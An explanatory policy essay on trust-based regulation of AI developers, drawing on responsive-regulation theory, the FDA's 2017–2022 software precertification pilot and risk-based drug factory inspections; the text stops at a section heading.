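# Can Regulators Lawfully and Reliably Treat AI Developers Differently by Trustworthiness?

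## What it means to regulate a company by its trustworthiness

Under trust-based regulation, a company's duties or permissions depend on the regulator's judgement of its reliability as well as on its product, activity or size. Agencies that oversee medicines, banks, aircraft and sensitive exports have all tried versions of it, letting some companies move faster or do more than others in the same business. Suppose two AI developers submit models that tests show to be equally capable, and the regulator approves one in a week but holds the other for four months because of who made it. This could be sound supervision or favouritism, and an outsider who saw only the approval dates could not tell which.

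### Four grounds for different treatment

Public argument about AI rules tends to run together four reasons that a regulator might have for treating two companies differently.

One ground for treating companies differently is what the product can do. The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for this. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, a guide from a group that evaluates AI models, the Act's safety requirements generally bind any company that used at least 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps of training) on a model it deploys in the EU. Another ground is what people use the product for, so a model used to read X-rays faces rules that it wouldn't face if used to write poems. A third is the company's size. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, proposed a federal framework covering only developers that pass the 10^25 mark and either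 earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, likewise keeps its fullest duties for developers with large revenues. The last ground is how far the regulator can trust the company, judged mainly by its track record of past violations, incidents, inspection results, and commitments kept or broken.

One way to tell whether a regulator is treating a company differently because of its trustworthiness is to imagine the same model, put to the same use, coming from a different company of the same size. If the regulator would decide differently, its decision is based on trust.

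Regulating a model is hard to separate in practice from regulating its developer, because the model's safety depends partly on the developer. A regulator might delay a release after inspecting the developer's servers and finding that an intruder could easily copy the model, which is evidence of a present hazard. It might also delay a release because the developer hid a break-in two years ago. In that case, the regulator is inferring future conduct from past conduct and needs a reason to think the inference is sound.

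Anthropic's framework would rule out the week-against-four-months case. It would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and forbid an agency to favour or penalise a developer on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record or dangerous capabilities. (Anthropic is one of the companies that such an agency would judge.) But a developer's track record would still affect its penalties. Fines would escalate with repeated violations, and one option in the framework would let the agency bar a developer from releasing further models until it had corrected earlier failings. A regulator that ignores track record entirely is hard to design, and probably nobody wants one.

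When an agency does not say whether it is acting out of distrust of a company or alarm about its product, even specialists may be unable to tell. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model off the market days after its launch. The order cited a jailbreak (a way to get around a model's safeguards). Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reported that Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had served in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery."

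### What trusted status changes, and what mistakes cost

Trusted status is a formal standing that gives a company lighter oversight or wider permission than others doing the same thing. A regulator can review a trusted company's products sooner or inspect its premises less often. It can allow the company to do things for which others need separate approval, sometimes through a tiered licence, which has levels that a company can gain or lose. It can accept the company's own certificate that a product meets the rules. It can also exclude a company it distrusts from a market or from government contracts. Some of these measures are much riskier to get wrong than others. A company that wrongly receives a faster review is still reviewed, so the mistake may do little harm, but wrongly letting a company certify its own products removes the check that would have exposed the mistake.

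A regulator can make two kinds of mistake. False trust is giving trusted status to a company that does not deserve it, and false distrust is restricting a reliable company. Most of the harm from false trust falls on the public and on honest competitors that spent money on precautions the trusted company skipped. False distrust hurts the company first, and then the customers who wait for its products or go without.

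Treating well-meaning firms as crooks also makes the regulator's job harder. The economist and lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which still shapes academic thinking about enforcement, that it uses up the goodwill that makes firms comply when nobody is watching. Resentful firms then organise and teach one another how to resist. But some companies will take advantage of a regulator that presumes good faith everywhere.

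Wrongly trusting a company is politically riskier for a regulator than wrongly distrusting one, because an accident at a trusted company gets more news coverage than a useful product arriving a year late. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the research on Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, warns that regulators may face severe criticism when people link an incident to a soft approach, and that the abrupt shift to toughness that follows can quickly destroy any existing trust. A regulator's own incentives may therefore push it towards false distrust, regardless of which error does more harm.

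The confidence a regulator needs before trusting a company depends on how much harm each possible error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the company is reliable, *F* the harm from trusting an unreliable company and *D* the harm from distrusting a reliable one. Trusting the company is the better choice only if (1 − *p*)*F* is smaller than *pD*, which means that *p* must exceed *F*/(*F* + *D*). The regulator needs to be just over 50% sure if the two errors are equally harmful, but more than 99% sure if false trust is 99 times as harmful. The best argument for having tiers is that this threshold depends on the privilege being granted. Modest evidence might justify reading a developer's safety file first, but it would fall far short of justifying release without any outside test.

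### From licensing models to regulating companies

In 2023 the strictest proposals for regulating frontier AI were for licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) described measures ranging from self-regulation and certification, through enforcement by a supervisory authority, to licences for deploying frontier models and potentially for developing them. American states passed transparency laws instead. Anthropic favoured that course at the time because it thought nobody yet understood the risks well enough to write good binding rules. Proposals for government approval have since returned. In June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to block dangerous releases. That power would still depend on a test of the model rather than the company, and would follow the pattern of aviation regulation, with protection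 against political favouritism.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that the law should regulate the company rather than its individual models. Their main example was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill whose duties attached to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it that September. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains largely to reasoning at length before it answered, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training FLOP are also hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or whether a stretch of training counts twice if a run crashes and has to repeat it. States could defensibly answer these questions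 in different ways. A law could instead apply to models with specified dangerous properties, but a developer could then avoid it by not looking for them.

Better drafting might fix some of that. It would not help with risks that lie outside any single model, and here Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to vet its staff, or quietly abolish an internal safety body. It might own a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it, neither very dangerous until someone connects them. They compare developers with banks rather than drug manufacturers. Once a drug has left the factory, little that the manufacturer does can make it more dangerous, so the law can sensibly examine drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky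 overnight, which is why much of banking law regulates the bank itself. A widely used AI system, which needs constant monitoring against new attacks, looks more like the bank. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) had also recommended a regime that focuses on the companies developing frontier systems, and suggested that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Developers might try to split their spending among subsidiaries. The law already has tools against that, such as the common-control tests in banking, and with so few companies at the frontier the manoeuvre would be hard to hide. The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies far below any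 spending threshold, and about those the authors admit that "we do not have any very good answer." (Ball has since joined OpenAI, as he announced on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He wrote the paper before that, but readers may want to know it.)

None of these rules yet depends on how trustworthy a developer is. The billion-dollar trigger measures scale, so two developers that each spend $2 billion a year would owe identical duties, even if one had a spotless record and the other had lied to its regulator twice. The same is true of SB 53, despite a slogan that suggests otherwise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims, but the law extends that trust to every covered developer on the same terms.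 Company-level rules do create a track record, because developers must report incidents, publish safety plans and perhaps submit to audits, and a regulator could later use that record to tell them apart.

### Responsive regulation

In Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, oversight tightens or relaxes according to how a company behaves. They took its core strategy, tit-for-tat, from John Scholz, who modelled enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner but both lose if both cheat. The firm wants to keep its compliance costs down, and the regulator wants compliance. Under conditions Scholz thought common, the regulator does best by cooperating at first, punishing the firm as soon as it cheats, and cooperating again as soon as it reforms.

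Braithwaite reached the same advice, though he was more skeptical of economic models. In fieldwork on nursing homes, mines and drug companies, he met managers who took expensive steps to comply even though the chance of a penalty was close to zero. They explained that it was the law or that the residents needed it. Starting with punishment insults such people, but relying on persuasion alone lets cynical managers take advantage. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, based on his experience with American price controls in the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would probably comply as long as the threat to the 5% was credible. These figures are one official's impression, not measurements, but they illustrate the point.

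The practical device is the enforcement pyramid. An agency starts with persuasion, then moves up to a warning letter, civil fines, criminal prosecution, and finally suspension or revocation of the company's licence. The intermediate sanctions matter because an agency that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air will rarely do so, and the stations know this. Intermediate sanctions also discourage stalling. A firm may find it cheaper to haggle with a regulator than to comply promptly, even with a rule it would eventually obey, but this advantage shrinks if haggling moves the firm up the pyramid.

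The theory would treat the two developers alike at the start. It could justify the four-month hold if the second developer had broken a rule or concealed something, but not if it merely had a bad reputation, and the hold should end once the developer had put things right. Ayres and Braithwaite warn against deciding in advance that certain firms are incorrigible. Their scheme is more generous in this respect than those in which every company has to earn its way into the trusted group.

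How well tit-for-tat regulation suits frontier AI is debatable. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that regulators have to rely more on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and that description fits AI about as well as any industry. But under tit-for-tat, the regulator reacts only after a loss. Scholz counted it a strength that a persistent cheat exploits the regulator only once. One loss is tolerable when the breach is unpaid sales tax, but if the first breach were the release of a model that helped someone make a biological weapon, no later escalation would undo it. Starting from trust therefore seems a reasonable policy for reporting duties but a poor one for permission to release the most dangerous systems.

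The evidence from other industries is also thinner than the theory's influence suggests. Regulatory Frontlines found 30 articles, covering 24 cases, that directly measured how well responsive regulation performed. It did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten, the result depended heavily on circumstances or there was no difference. Half of the favourable findings included no numbers, and many of the studies looked at schemes less than five years old. The failures follow a pattern. Frontline officials who gain discretion without training or written guidance can become inconsistent or play favourites. Some companies also have the legally required compliance systems on paper but don't apply them. Closer monitoring can uncover this problem, but the threat of heavy sanctions cannot.

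### What "lawfully" and "reliably" require

To delay the second developer's model lawfully, the regulator needs a statute that lets it consider the company's record. It also has to follow fair procedures, respect constitutional limits such as the protection of speech, and be able to show a court the evidence and reasoning that led from the record to the delay. All of this requires written criteria, because a developer can hardly contest a finding that it is untrustworthy if no one has said what trustworthiness means. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, June 2026), Ball complained that the United States had acquired a de facto licensing system for frontier models in which nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

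An agency could meet every legal requirement and still use a worthless measure of trustworthiness. A reliable measure has to predict what a company will do next. Two competent inspectors should reach roughly the same answer with it, and a company should not be able to raise its score without becoming more trustworthy. Even a measure that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the companies it flags when evaders are rare. If 5 companies in 100 are evaders, as in Bowles's figure, a test that catches 90% of evaders and wrongly flags 10% of other companies will flag, on average, 4.5 evaders and 9.5 non-evaders. About two-thirds of the flagged companies would therefore be non-evaders.

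A bank supervisor can at least discover such a problem, because there are thousands of banks and some fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the AI frontier at five to ten. With so few companies, and hopefully very few disasters, a regulator could rate developers for a decade without learning whether its ratings predicted anything.

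## The FDA's trial of precertifying software makers, 2017 to 2022

The closest precedent for rating AI developers also involved very few companies. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked with nine makers of medical software on a pilot called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert. The FDA planned to examine a company thoroughly once and then let its products reach patients after a shorter review or none. It never precertified any company. It ended the pilot because it lacked the legal power to run the scheme, though its own tests suggest that this was not the only major problem.

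### Why frequent updates strained product review

The pilot covered software that does a medical job by itself, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, but not software inside a device such as a pacemaker. American law regulates both product by product, under a system Congress set up in 1976. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually files a premarket notification (a 510(k)) to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If nothing comparable exists, the maker can use the De Novo process, in which the FDA creates a new category for the device and sets the conditions that products in it must meet. The maker must file again for a later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

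According to the working model in the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), hardware makers modify their products every few months to years, and software developers every few weeks to months. Reviewing each significant change separately can delay a fix as easily as a mistake. Another problem, according to Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the FDA's digital health centre, was that the agency learned little about how products performed after release. His complaint appears in RAPS's *MedCon* (2022), a conference report from a professional society for regulatory staff.

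The FDA also reasoned that Pre-Cert would reduce duplication. Much of the software paperwork in an application describes how the company writes, tests and corrects its code, which is largely the same for all its products. Reviewers read this paperwork as indirect evidence of a sound development process. Under Pre-Cert, the FDA could examine the process itself once and stop asking for the paperwork with every application. This was the most persuasive part of the case for Pre-Cert, because it doesn't depend on good companies making no mistakes.

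### The working model, step by step

The FDA let each applicant define the business unit to be appraised, because culture can vary a lot inside a large firm. Agency staff (or eventually accredited outsiders) would then spend two to five days on an "excellence appraisal". They would look for product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a "proactive culture", by which the FDA meant watching for problems and learning from users. These five principles covered twelve areas of practice, from leadership to the control of outside suppliers.

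For the appraisal, each company would choose which processes and performance measures to use to demonstrate its excellence. FDA staff would not be conducting an audit or looking mainly for violations. This accommodated firms with unusual methods, but it also gave companies plenty of room to choose measures that flattered them. In one of the FDA's own examples, a company shows that it learns from experience by tracking how quickly it brings changes to market and whether users feel positive or negative about new features. A company could improve on both measures without making its software any safer.

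The FDA would give a successful company one of two levels of precertification, in effect a simple tiered licence. Level 1 was for companies that satisfied all five principles but had little or no experience delivering products. Level 2 also required a proven track record, by which the FDA meant experience developing and maintaining products more than an absence of past violations.

The company would next work out whether a particular product needed review. It would classify the product with a scheme from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the part that the software plays in the medical decision. Software might only inform a doctor, or it might guide the next step in care, or it might itself diagnose or treat. FDA staff would confirm the classification. The agency proposed these rules for precertified companies:

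| Risk type | What the software does | New product | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Diagnoses or treats a critical condition | Short review | Short review | No review |
| III | Guides care for a critical condition, or diagnoses or treats a serious one | Short review | Level 1: short review. Level 2: no review | No review |
| II | Informs decisions about a critical condition, guides care for a serious one, or diagnoses or treats a non-serious one | Level 1: short review. Level 2: no review | No review | No review |
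| I | Informs decisions about a serious condition, or informs or guides care for a non-serious one | No review | No review | No review |

If two precertified companies at different levels launched the same type II product, the FDA would review only the Level 1 company's product. As the possible harm grew, the agency required more evidence of trustworthiness to skip review, and no amount of evidence would let a company launch a type III or IV product without it. The table also addressed the update problem by allowing minor changes to even the riskiest software without review.

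The short review would leave out documents about general development practice. Reviewers would still see the product's clinical algorithm and the data behind it, an analysis of its hazards and security threats, its labelling and its test results. They might watch a demonstration over a shared screen instead of reading a description.

After launch, the company would send the FDA regular summaries of its performance measures, perhaps every quarter, and explain anything unusual in them. The agency did not plan to publish these summaries. It could appraise the company again after recurring safety problems, repeated failures in the short review, a merger or a major reorganisation. Reappraisal after a merger or reorganisation is sensible, because either can remove the managers who earned the certificate. The FDA was less clear about what would happen to a precertified company that misbehaved. When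 Diane Johnson of Johnson & Johnson raised enforcement at a workshop in January 2018, Bakul Patel, the FDA official responsible for digital health, replied that the agency did not yet have a precise idea, as Mezher reported in *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program* (2018).

### What the pilot tested

The FDA picked nine companies for the pilot in September 2017: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It wanted them to represent a range of developers, according to its *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions*. It stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more people or organisations, according to its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert)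 Pilot Program* (2022). In 2019 the FDA also recruited other companies that were about to submit a product.

For the first test, FDA staff took applications that the agency had already reviewed and extracted the material that would belong in a short review. They added a mock appraisal summary, written from visits to the pilot companies and from public comments. According to the FDA's mid-year update (2019), experienced reviewers generally reported that they could reach a decision from this material. This was weak evidence for precertification, because the summary did not come from an appraisal of the company whose product was under review. The test could show whether the short file contained the right kinds of information, but not whether an appraisal can tell good companies from bad ones.

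Reviewers could work with either a bare statement that a company was precertified or a full report of its appraisal. A mid-length summary raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. Lenz (2022) pointed out in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* that writing the full report might be as much work as producing the documents it was supposed to replace.

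The second test put new products through both an ordinary review and a mock one. The FDA appraised the company, which also filed an ordinary application. Agency staff then assembled a mock short file and gave it to a separate team, which could ask for withheld parts of the application if it found a gap. The official decision always rested on the ordinary review. The agency described this design in a test plan, also part of the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019). It hoped to find that a company's overall excellence was highly correlated with the excellence of its individual products. It would consider the model confirmed once the framework stopped changing from one submission to the next, which is an odd standard because a framework can stop changing and still be wrong.

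The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reports that the appraisals gave reviewers useful context, but that how much of the hidden material they needed to reach the same outcome as an ordinary review varied from case to case. The agency judged it essential for reviewers to have the documents that connected the clinical evidence and the product's performance to its intended use. It also had trouble finding measures of whether patients benefited, which was a serious gap because the scheme relied heavily on monitoring after release.

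It is unclear how many cases these findings are based on. The FDA reported "several" in-person appraisals without giving a total, and it did not state how many products went through both reviews. It acknowledged that few devices had been available.

In the appraisals, FDA staff learned more from figures that tracked how a company's processes worked over time than from its written procedures. This is encouraging, because a common failure in responsive regulation is that a company's compliance system exists only on paper. But companies kept different figures and calculated them in different ways. Staff ended up with more than 250 overlapping measures, and some would be easy to manipulate. One divides a product's critical defects by all the defects reported for it. A company with 10 critical defects among 100 has a rate of 10%. If it starts logging another 100 trivial faults, the rate falls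 to 5%, even though the product still has the same 10 critical defects.

The FDA also set no criteria before the early appraisals, because it did not want to constrain the design too soon. The results were therefore not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. The agency concluded that any permanent scheme would have to define in advance what it was assessing, and would need dedicated, specially trained teams to apply the definitions consistently.

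Companies enjoyed being appraised. Damien McPhillips of Boston Scientific told the conference that RAPS covered that the appraisal had left the company's teams feeling empowered. O'Leary said that some firms had expected an inspection and found something closer to a discussion, in which people may well be more candid. But every company in the pilot had volunteered. Trust ratings are needed mainly because of companies with something to hide, and friendly discussions with volunteers reveal little about how the method would work on those companies.

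The FDA's most damaging finding for the "no review" entries in its table was that appraisals would not be enough to replace product-specific reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The agency could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. Lenz read this as possible confirmation that moderate-risk devices need premarket review even when their maker has passed an appraisal much stricter than the ordinary quality rules. This is not very surprising, because a careful company can still test its software on patients who differ from those who will use it, and an appraiser who studies the company's general habits may never notice.

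### The missing legal power

The FDA lacked the legal authority to waive review, however well it appraised companies. In its January 2019 test plan, the agency conceded that it would need additional legislative authority to let precertified companies take lower-risk products straight to market. Until it had that authority, those companies would have to file the same applications as everyone else.

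The FDA hoped it could at least run the short review under the De Novo process, and it explained how in a third document from the *Software Precertification Program* (2019), on the regulatory framework. Staff would keep the appraisal records in a master file, and the company's application would refer to that file instead of repeating its contents. The agency would still receive everything the law required, but at different times. If it authorised the product, the conditions for the new category, known as special controls, could include parts of the appraisal.

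This workaround ran into trouble because special controls apply to a type of device, not to a company, so the FDA could not confine their effects to the pilot's participants. Suppose it had authorised a participant's app for detecting sleep apnoea on condition that the maker tested each update in a certain way. Any company that later wanted to sell an equivalent app would have had to meet the same condition, even if it had never taken part in Pre-Cert. Relying on De Novo also shut out most products, since it is open only to certain new types of device, so the FDA could not try the approach on a broad sample. The agency also could not make participants hand over information that the statute did not already require. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that the FDA found hard to compare.

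In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith sent the FDA a letter with at least 50 questions, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Elizabeth Warren, Colleagues Pen Critical Letter* (2018). They asked where the agency would find statutory authority for the programme and how it would pay for it without the usual user fees. Medtech Insight's *One Small Step For US FDA, But Maybe A Giant Leap* (2019) reported that another critic asked whether the programme gave certain companies an unfair advantage.

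Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green who advises device companies, saw Pre-Cert as a trade in which the industry would get faster approvals and the FDA would get more authority. He said in Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program* that companies should look closely at what they would give up. When the agency admitted in 2022 that it needed Congress to act, Thompson felt vindicated. He said it had wasted time and resources on a programme it should have known it had no power to run, and he blamed the industry for encouraging it, as Al-Faruque reported in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (2022).

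That criticism is a little harsh, because a pilot is a reasonable way to find out what a new law should contain, and the FDA had acknowledged in its working model that full implementation might require a new law. But the FDA finished without a proposal that Congress could have enacted. It asked for a new route, alongside the existing ones, in which it could adjust its requirements to the latest science, a product's risks and benefits, and its performance in use. Lenz noted that the agency gave no details of this framework, and Thompson feared that it wanted "unbridled power".

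The pilot's difficulties suggest that such a statute would have to let the FDA vary a product's premarket requirements based on an assessment of its maker, a power the agency would have needed to apply the "no review" entries. Congress would also have to let the FDA demand company-level data from companies that opt in, and impose conditions on them that do not bind their competitors. A fair law would also specify how a company loses its status and how it can appeal.

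### Attempts to revive the idea

Steve Silverman, a former head of compliance in the FDA's device centre, defended precertification in *Digital Health Precertification*, an opinion piece written after the pilot ended. He argued that regulators evaluate traditional devices as "locked" designs, whereas digital products improve continuously, and that treating software the same way stifles the agility that makes it useful. Pre-Cert would have rewarded companies for keeping up their quality, while higher-risk products still faced ordinary review. He thought the FDA had made a political mistake by consulting device makers, technology firms and patient groups but neglecting Congress, so it had to fit an ambitious scheme into the De Novo process. He wanted the agency to involve Congress while redesigning the programme instead of presenting a finished plan.

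Silverman is probably right that the FDA should have gone to Congress sooner, though he goes too far in claiming that Congress did not know about the pilot, since he cites the senators' letter himself. He also writes as though companies had used the fast track, when every product in the tests went through ordinary review. And he blames the law for nearly all of the pilot's problems, but even if the FDA had gained the authority to act on its appraisals, they would not have been specific enough to act on.

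The FDA handed further work to the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, a public-private body. In July 2026 the agency's web page, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, still described the pilot as completed and a new approach as requiring a change in legislation.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical images, petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from 510(k) review. A manufacturer of diagnostic software would qualify if it already had one clearance for a related product and adopted a plan for monitoring, transparency and training. This test was cruder than Pre-Cert's, because it would have accepted a single past clearance as the sign of a competent company instead of spending days studying the company. The proposal built on one from the first Trump administration, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S.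 FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, Harrison.ai argued that delay was harmful because the United States could be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033, yet AI assists with only about 1% of its diagnostic radiology tasks, far less than in Europe or the Asia-Pacific region.

*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that the FDA received more than 45 comments and refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Most of the comments opposed the petition. The RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products, including some built on new architectures or data sources, as well as improvements to old ones.

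The agency's reasons are relevant to any attempt to infer a company's future work from its past. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* describes a letter in which the FDA wrote that a clearance may not show that the manufacturer is good at the processes behind the cleared device, or even has experience with them. The FDA had some evidence for this, because over several years it had put on hold every application that it eventually cleared under one product code for such software. Each had deficiencies, including in performance testing or its results, and many came from manufacturers with an earlier authorisation. One past clearance evidently doesn't guarantee a sound application. It is harder to say whether experience helps at all, because a 100% hold rate doesn't show whether experienced companies made fewer or less serious errors.

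The FDA also doubted that monitoring after release would catch mistakes in time. The petition had assumed that radiologists would readily notice if a change made the software worse. But in breast screening, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy, so a patient may undergo an unnecessary biopsy before anyone records the error.

For manufacturers that want to update often, the agency recommended predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes in advance how the software may change and how it will test each change, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the product. Thompson had favoured much the same approach in 2022, saying the agency could adopt it under existing law. These plans meet much of the need that led to Pre-Cert without requiring the FDA to decide which companies deserve its trust.

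## Drug manufacturers: inspections, quality ratings and sanctions based on past conduct

The FDA could not waive review for a software maker with good habits, but it has long used drug manufacturers' records to make narrower decisions. A company with a good record must still show that each new drug is safe and effective, or that a generic matches the original. The record affects how soon inspectors return to a factory, whether they visit before the FDA approves a new product, and what the company must file when it changes its manufacturing process. If a company has lied to the FDA, the agency may stop reviewing its applications.

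### Choosing which factories to inspect

American law once required the FDA to inspect domestic drug factories every two years. In 2012 Congress amended section 510(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to require a schedule based on the "known safety risks" of each factory, domestic or foreign. The FDA had been ranking factories by risk since 2005, and Congress largely adopted its criteria, according to *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018), the manual for the system from the FDA's drug centre (CDER). The statute therefore clearly allows the FDA to treat factories differently because of their past.

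FDA has to choose which drug manufacturing sites to inspect. Its *FY2025 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 5,953 sites and 1,248 quality inspections in the year to September 2025.

The site selection model gives each factory a risk score. Some factors concern the product, such as whether it must be sterile, how close an effective dose is to a harmful one, and how many patients take it. Others are the type of work the factory does, the time since its last inspection, its compliance history, its recalls and defect reports, and what recognised foreign regulators found there. Two factories making the same injection for the same number of patients can get different scores because one has broken the rules before, and to that extent the system is trust-based regulation.

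Outsiders can't easily judge how much compliance history counts, because the manual lists the factors without their weights. However, the procedures around the model limit the influence of compliance history. The FDA schedules any factory that it has never routinely inspected, whatever its score. Factories whose last inspection received the worst of three classifications, "official action indicated", leave the routine list, and enforcement staff decide when to go back. The model therefore uses compliance history mainly to rank factories whose latest result was acceptable, meaning "voluntary action indicated" or "no action indicated".

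In 2022 Congress added a more questionable factor, the compliance history of other factories in the same country or region. This may be a reasonable stopgap when the FDA knows little about a site, but a careful manufacturer can't control how other factories there are run. National reputations can also mislead. In the 2025 figures, 8% of inspections in China ended in the worst classification, compared with 21.6% in the United States. This hardly supports assuming that Chinese factories are worse run, though it doesn't show that they are better run either, because the FDA doesn't pick sites at random.

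### Whether inspection results predict failures

The largest direct test of whether inspections predict quality problems comes from medical devices, not drugs. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) followed device plants over seven years. Their data covered 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, 2017). Inspection results reliably predicted later recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but became unreliable with repeat visits by the same investigator.

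George Ball, Siemsen and Shah found that, whatever the result of the inspection, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third. These percentages measure the effect of a familiar investigator, not the added risk at a plant with a bad result. The 57% figure is less certain because only 171 of the inspections were third visits, according to the study's online appendix. Siemsen thought that plants might relax their standards once managers knew the investigator. The researchers estimated that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel, which seems good value. The reliability of a track record therefore appears to depend on the independence of the people who compile it.

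The FDA converts ten years of a drug manufacturing site's inspection results into a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores for better compliance. Its *Fiscal Year 2022 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2023) gives a median score of 4.96 for sites with more than one recall event that year and 7.00 for the rest. This large gap shows a correlation between low scores and repeated recalls, but it does not test whether scores predict recalls, because a recall can itself prompt an inspection that lowers the score.

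Inspection results are also much better for finding bad factories than excellent ones. According to FDA's *Fiscal Year 2023 Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* (2024), 94% of sites had one of the two acceptable classifications at their latest inspection. A regulator therefore could not use these classifications to pick out the best tenth of factories for special privileges.

Prediction is harder still because a bad inspection result changes what a factory does next. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported that drug shortages tended to follow the worst inspection results, perhaps because repairs disrupted production. In *Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages*, Wang and Anand (2025) re-examined this using instrumental variables, a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the inspection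 result from the effect of the factory's condition. They found that the worst results reduced the risk of later shortages, and that milder criticism helped less. If they are right, some factories will do well after a bad rating because it forced them to improve, and a regulator checking its ratings could mistake this for evidence that the rating was wrong.

Inspecting a factory less often may worsen its compliance. RAPS reported on a study of FDA inspections abroad from 2012 to 2022, led by Duke University economist Emily Cuddy, in which longer gaps between inspections were associated with worse compliance. This is a problem for any scheme that rewards a good record with fewer inspections, since the inspections may be part of the reason the record is good.

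### Approvals and manufacturing changes

An application for a new drug names the factories that will make it. For each factory, the FDA decides whether to inspect, request records, or rely on an earlier inspection by its own staff or by European, British or Swiss regulators. It treats a factory as higher risk if the factory has serious past violations, has never had an FDA visit, or has not shown it can do the work. A company with a good record can therefore avoid an inspection and the wait for it.

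A factory's bad record can block a drug's approval. In the same 2025 report, the FDA analysed nearly 10,000 applications and supplements from two years that required it to assess a factory. By May 2026 it had declined to approve 12% of them in their current form because of problems at a factory. In more than half of those cases, roughly 600 or more, the factory already had the worst inspection status, or was provisionally heading for it, when the company applied. The agency pointed out that applicants could have prevented many of the refusals by naming only compliant factories. The drug itself may have succeeded in its trials, and the applicant's only mistake may have been hiring the wrong contractor.

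After a drug is approved, the company's quality system affects how freely it can change its manufacturing process. American rules normally require FDA approval before a major change, a notice for a moderate one, and a mention in the annual report for a minor one. ICH Q12, a guideline adopted in 2019 by an international body of drug regulators and industry associations, offers two main ways to reduce these requirements. First, the company and the regulator can agree on a list of "established conditions", the manufacturing details that are legally binding because the drug's quality depends on them. The company must report changes to anything on the list but manages other changes through its own quality system. Second, the company can ask the regulator to approve a protocol for a future change, much like the change control plans for medical software, and then make the change with a simpler filing.

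Suppose a tablet maker proves that its mixer gives the same result at any speed between 10 and 20 revolutions a minute. It might keep the exact speed off the list and adjust it within that range without asking anyone. Under Q12 this freedom depends on an effective quality system, which inspectors can check, and the regulator may restrict it if they find the system wanting. But the company also needs evidence about the particular process. A manufacturer with a spotless record that doesn't know what mixing speed does to its tablets gets no latitude over mixing speed. This combination is more cautious than Pre-Cert's "no review" entries. (Q12 has had less effect in Europe, where regulators warned that established conditions did not fully fit existing EU law.)

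### Rating the quality of management

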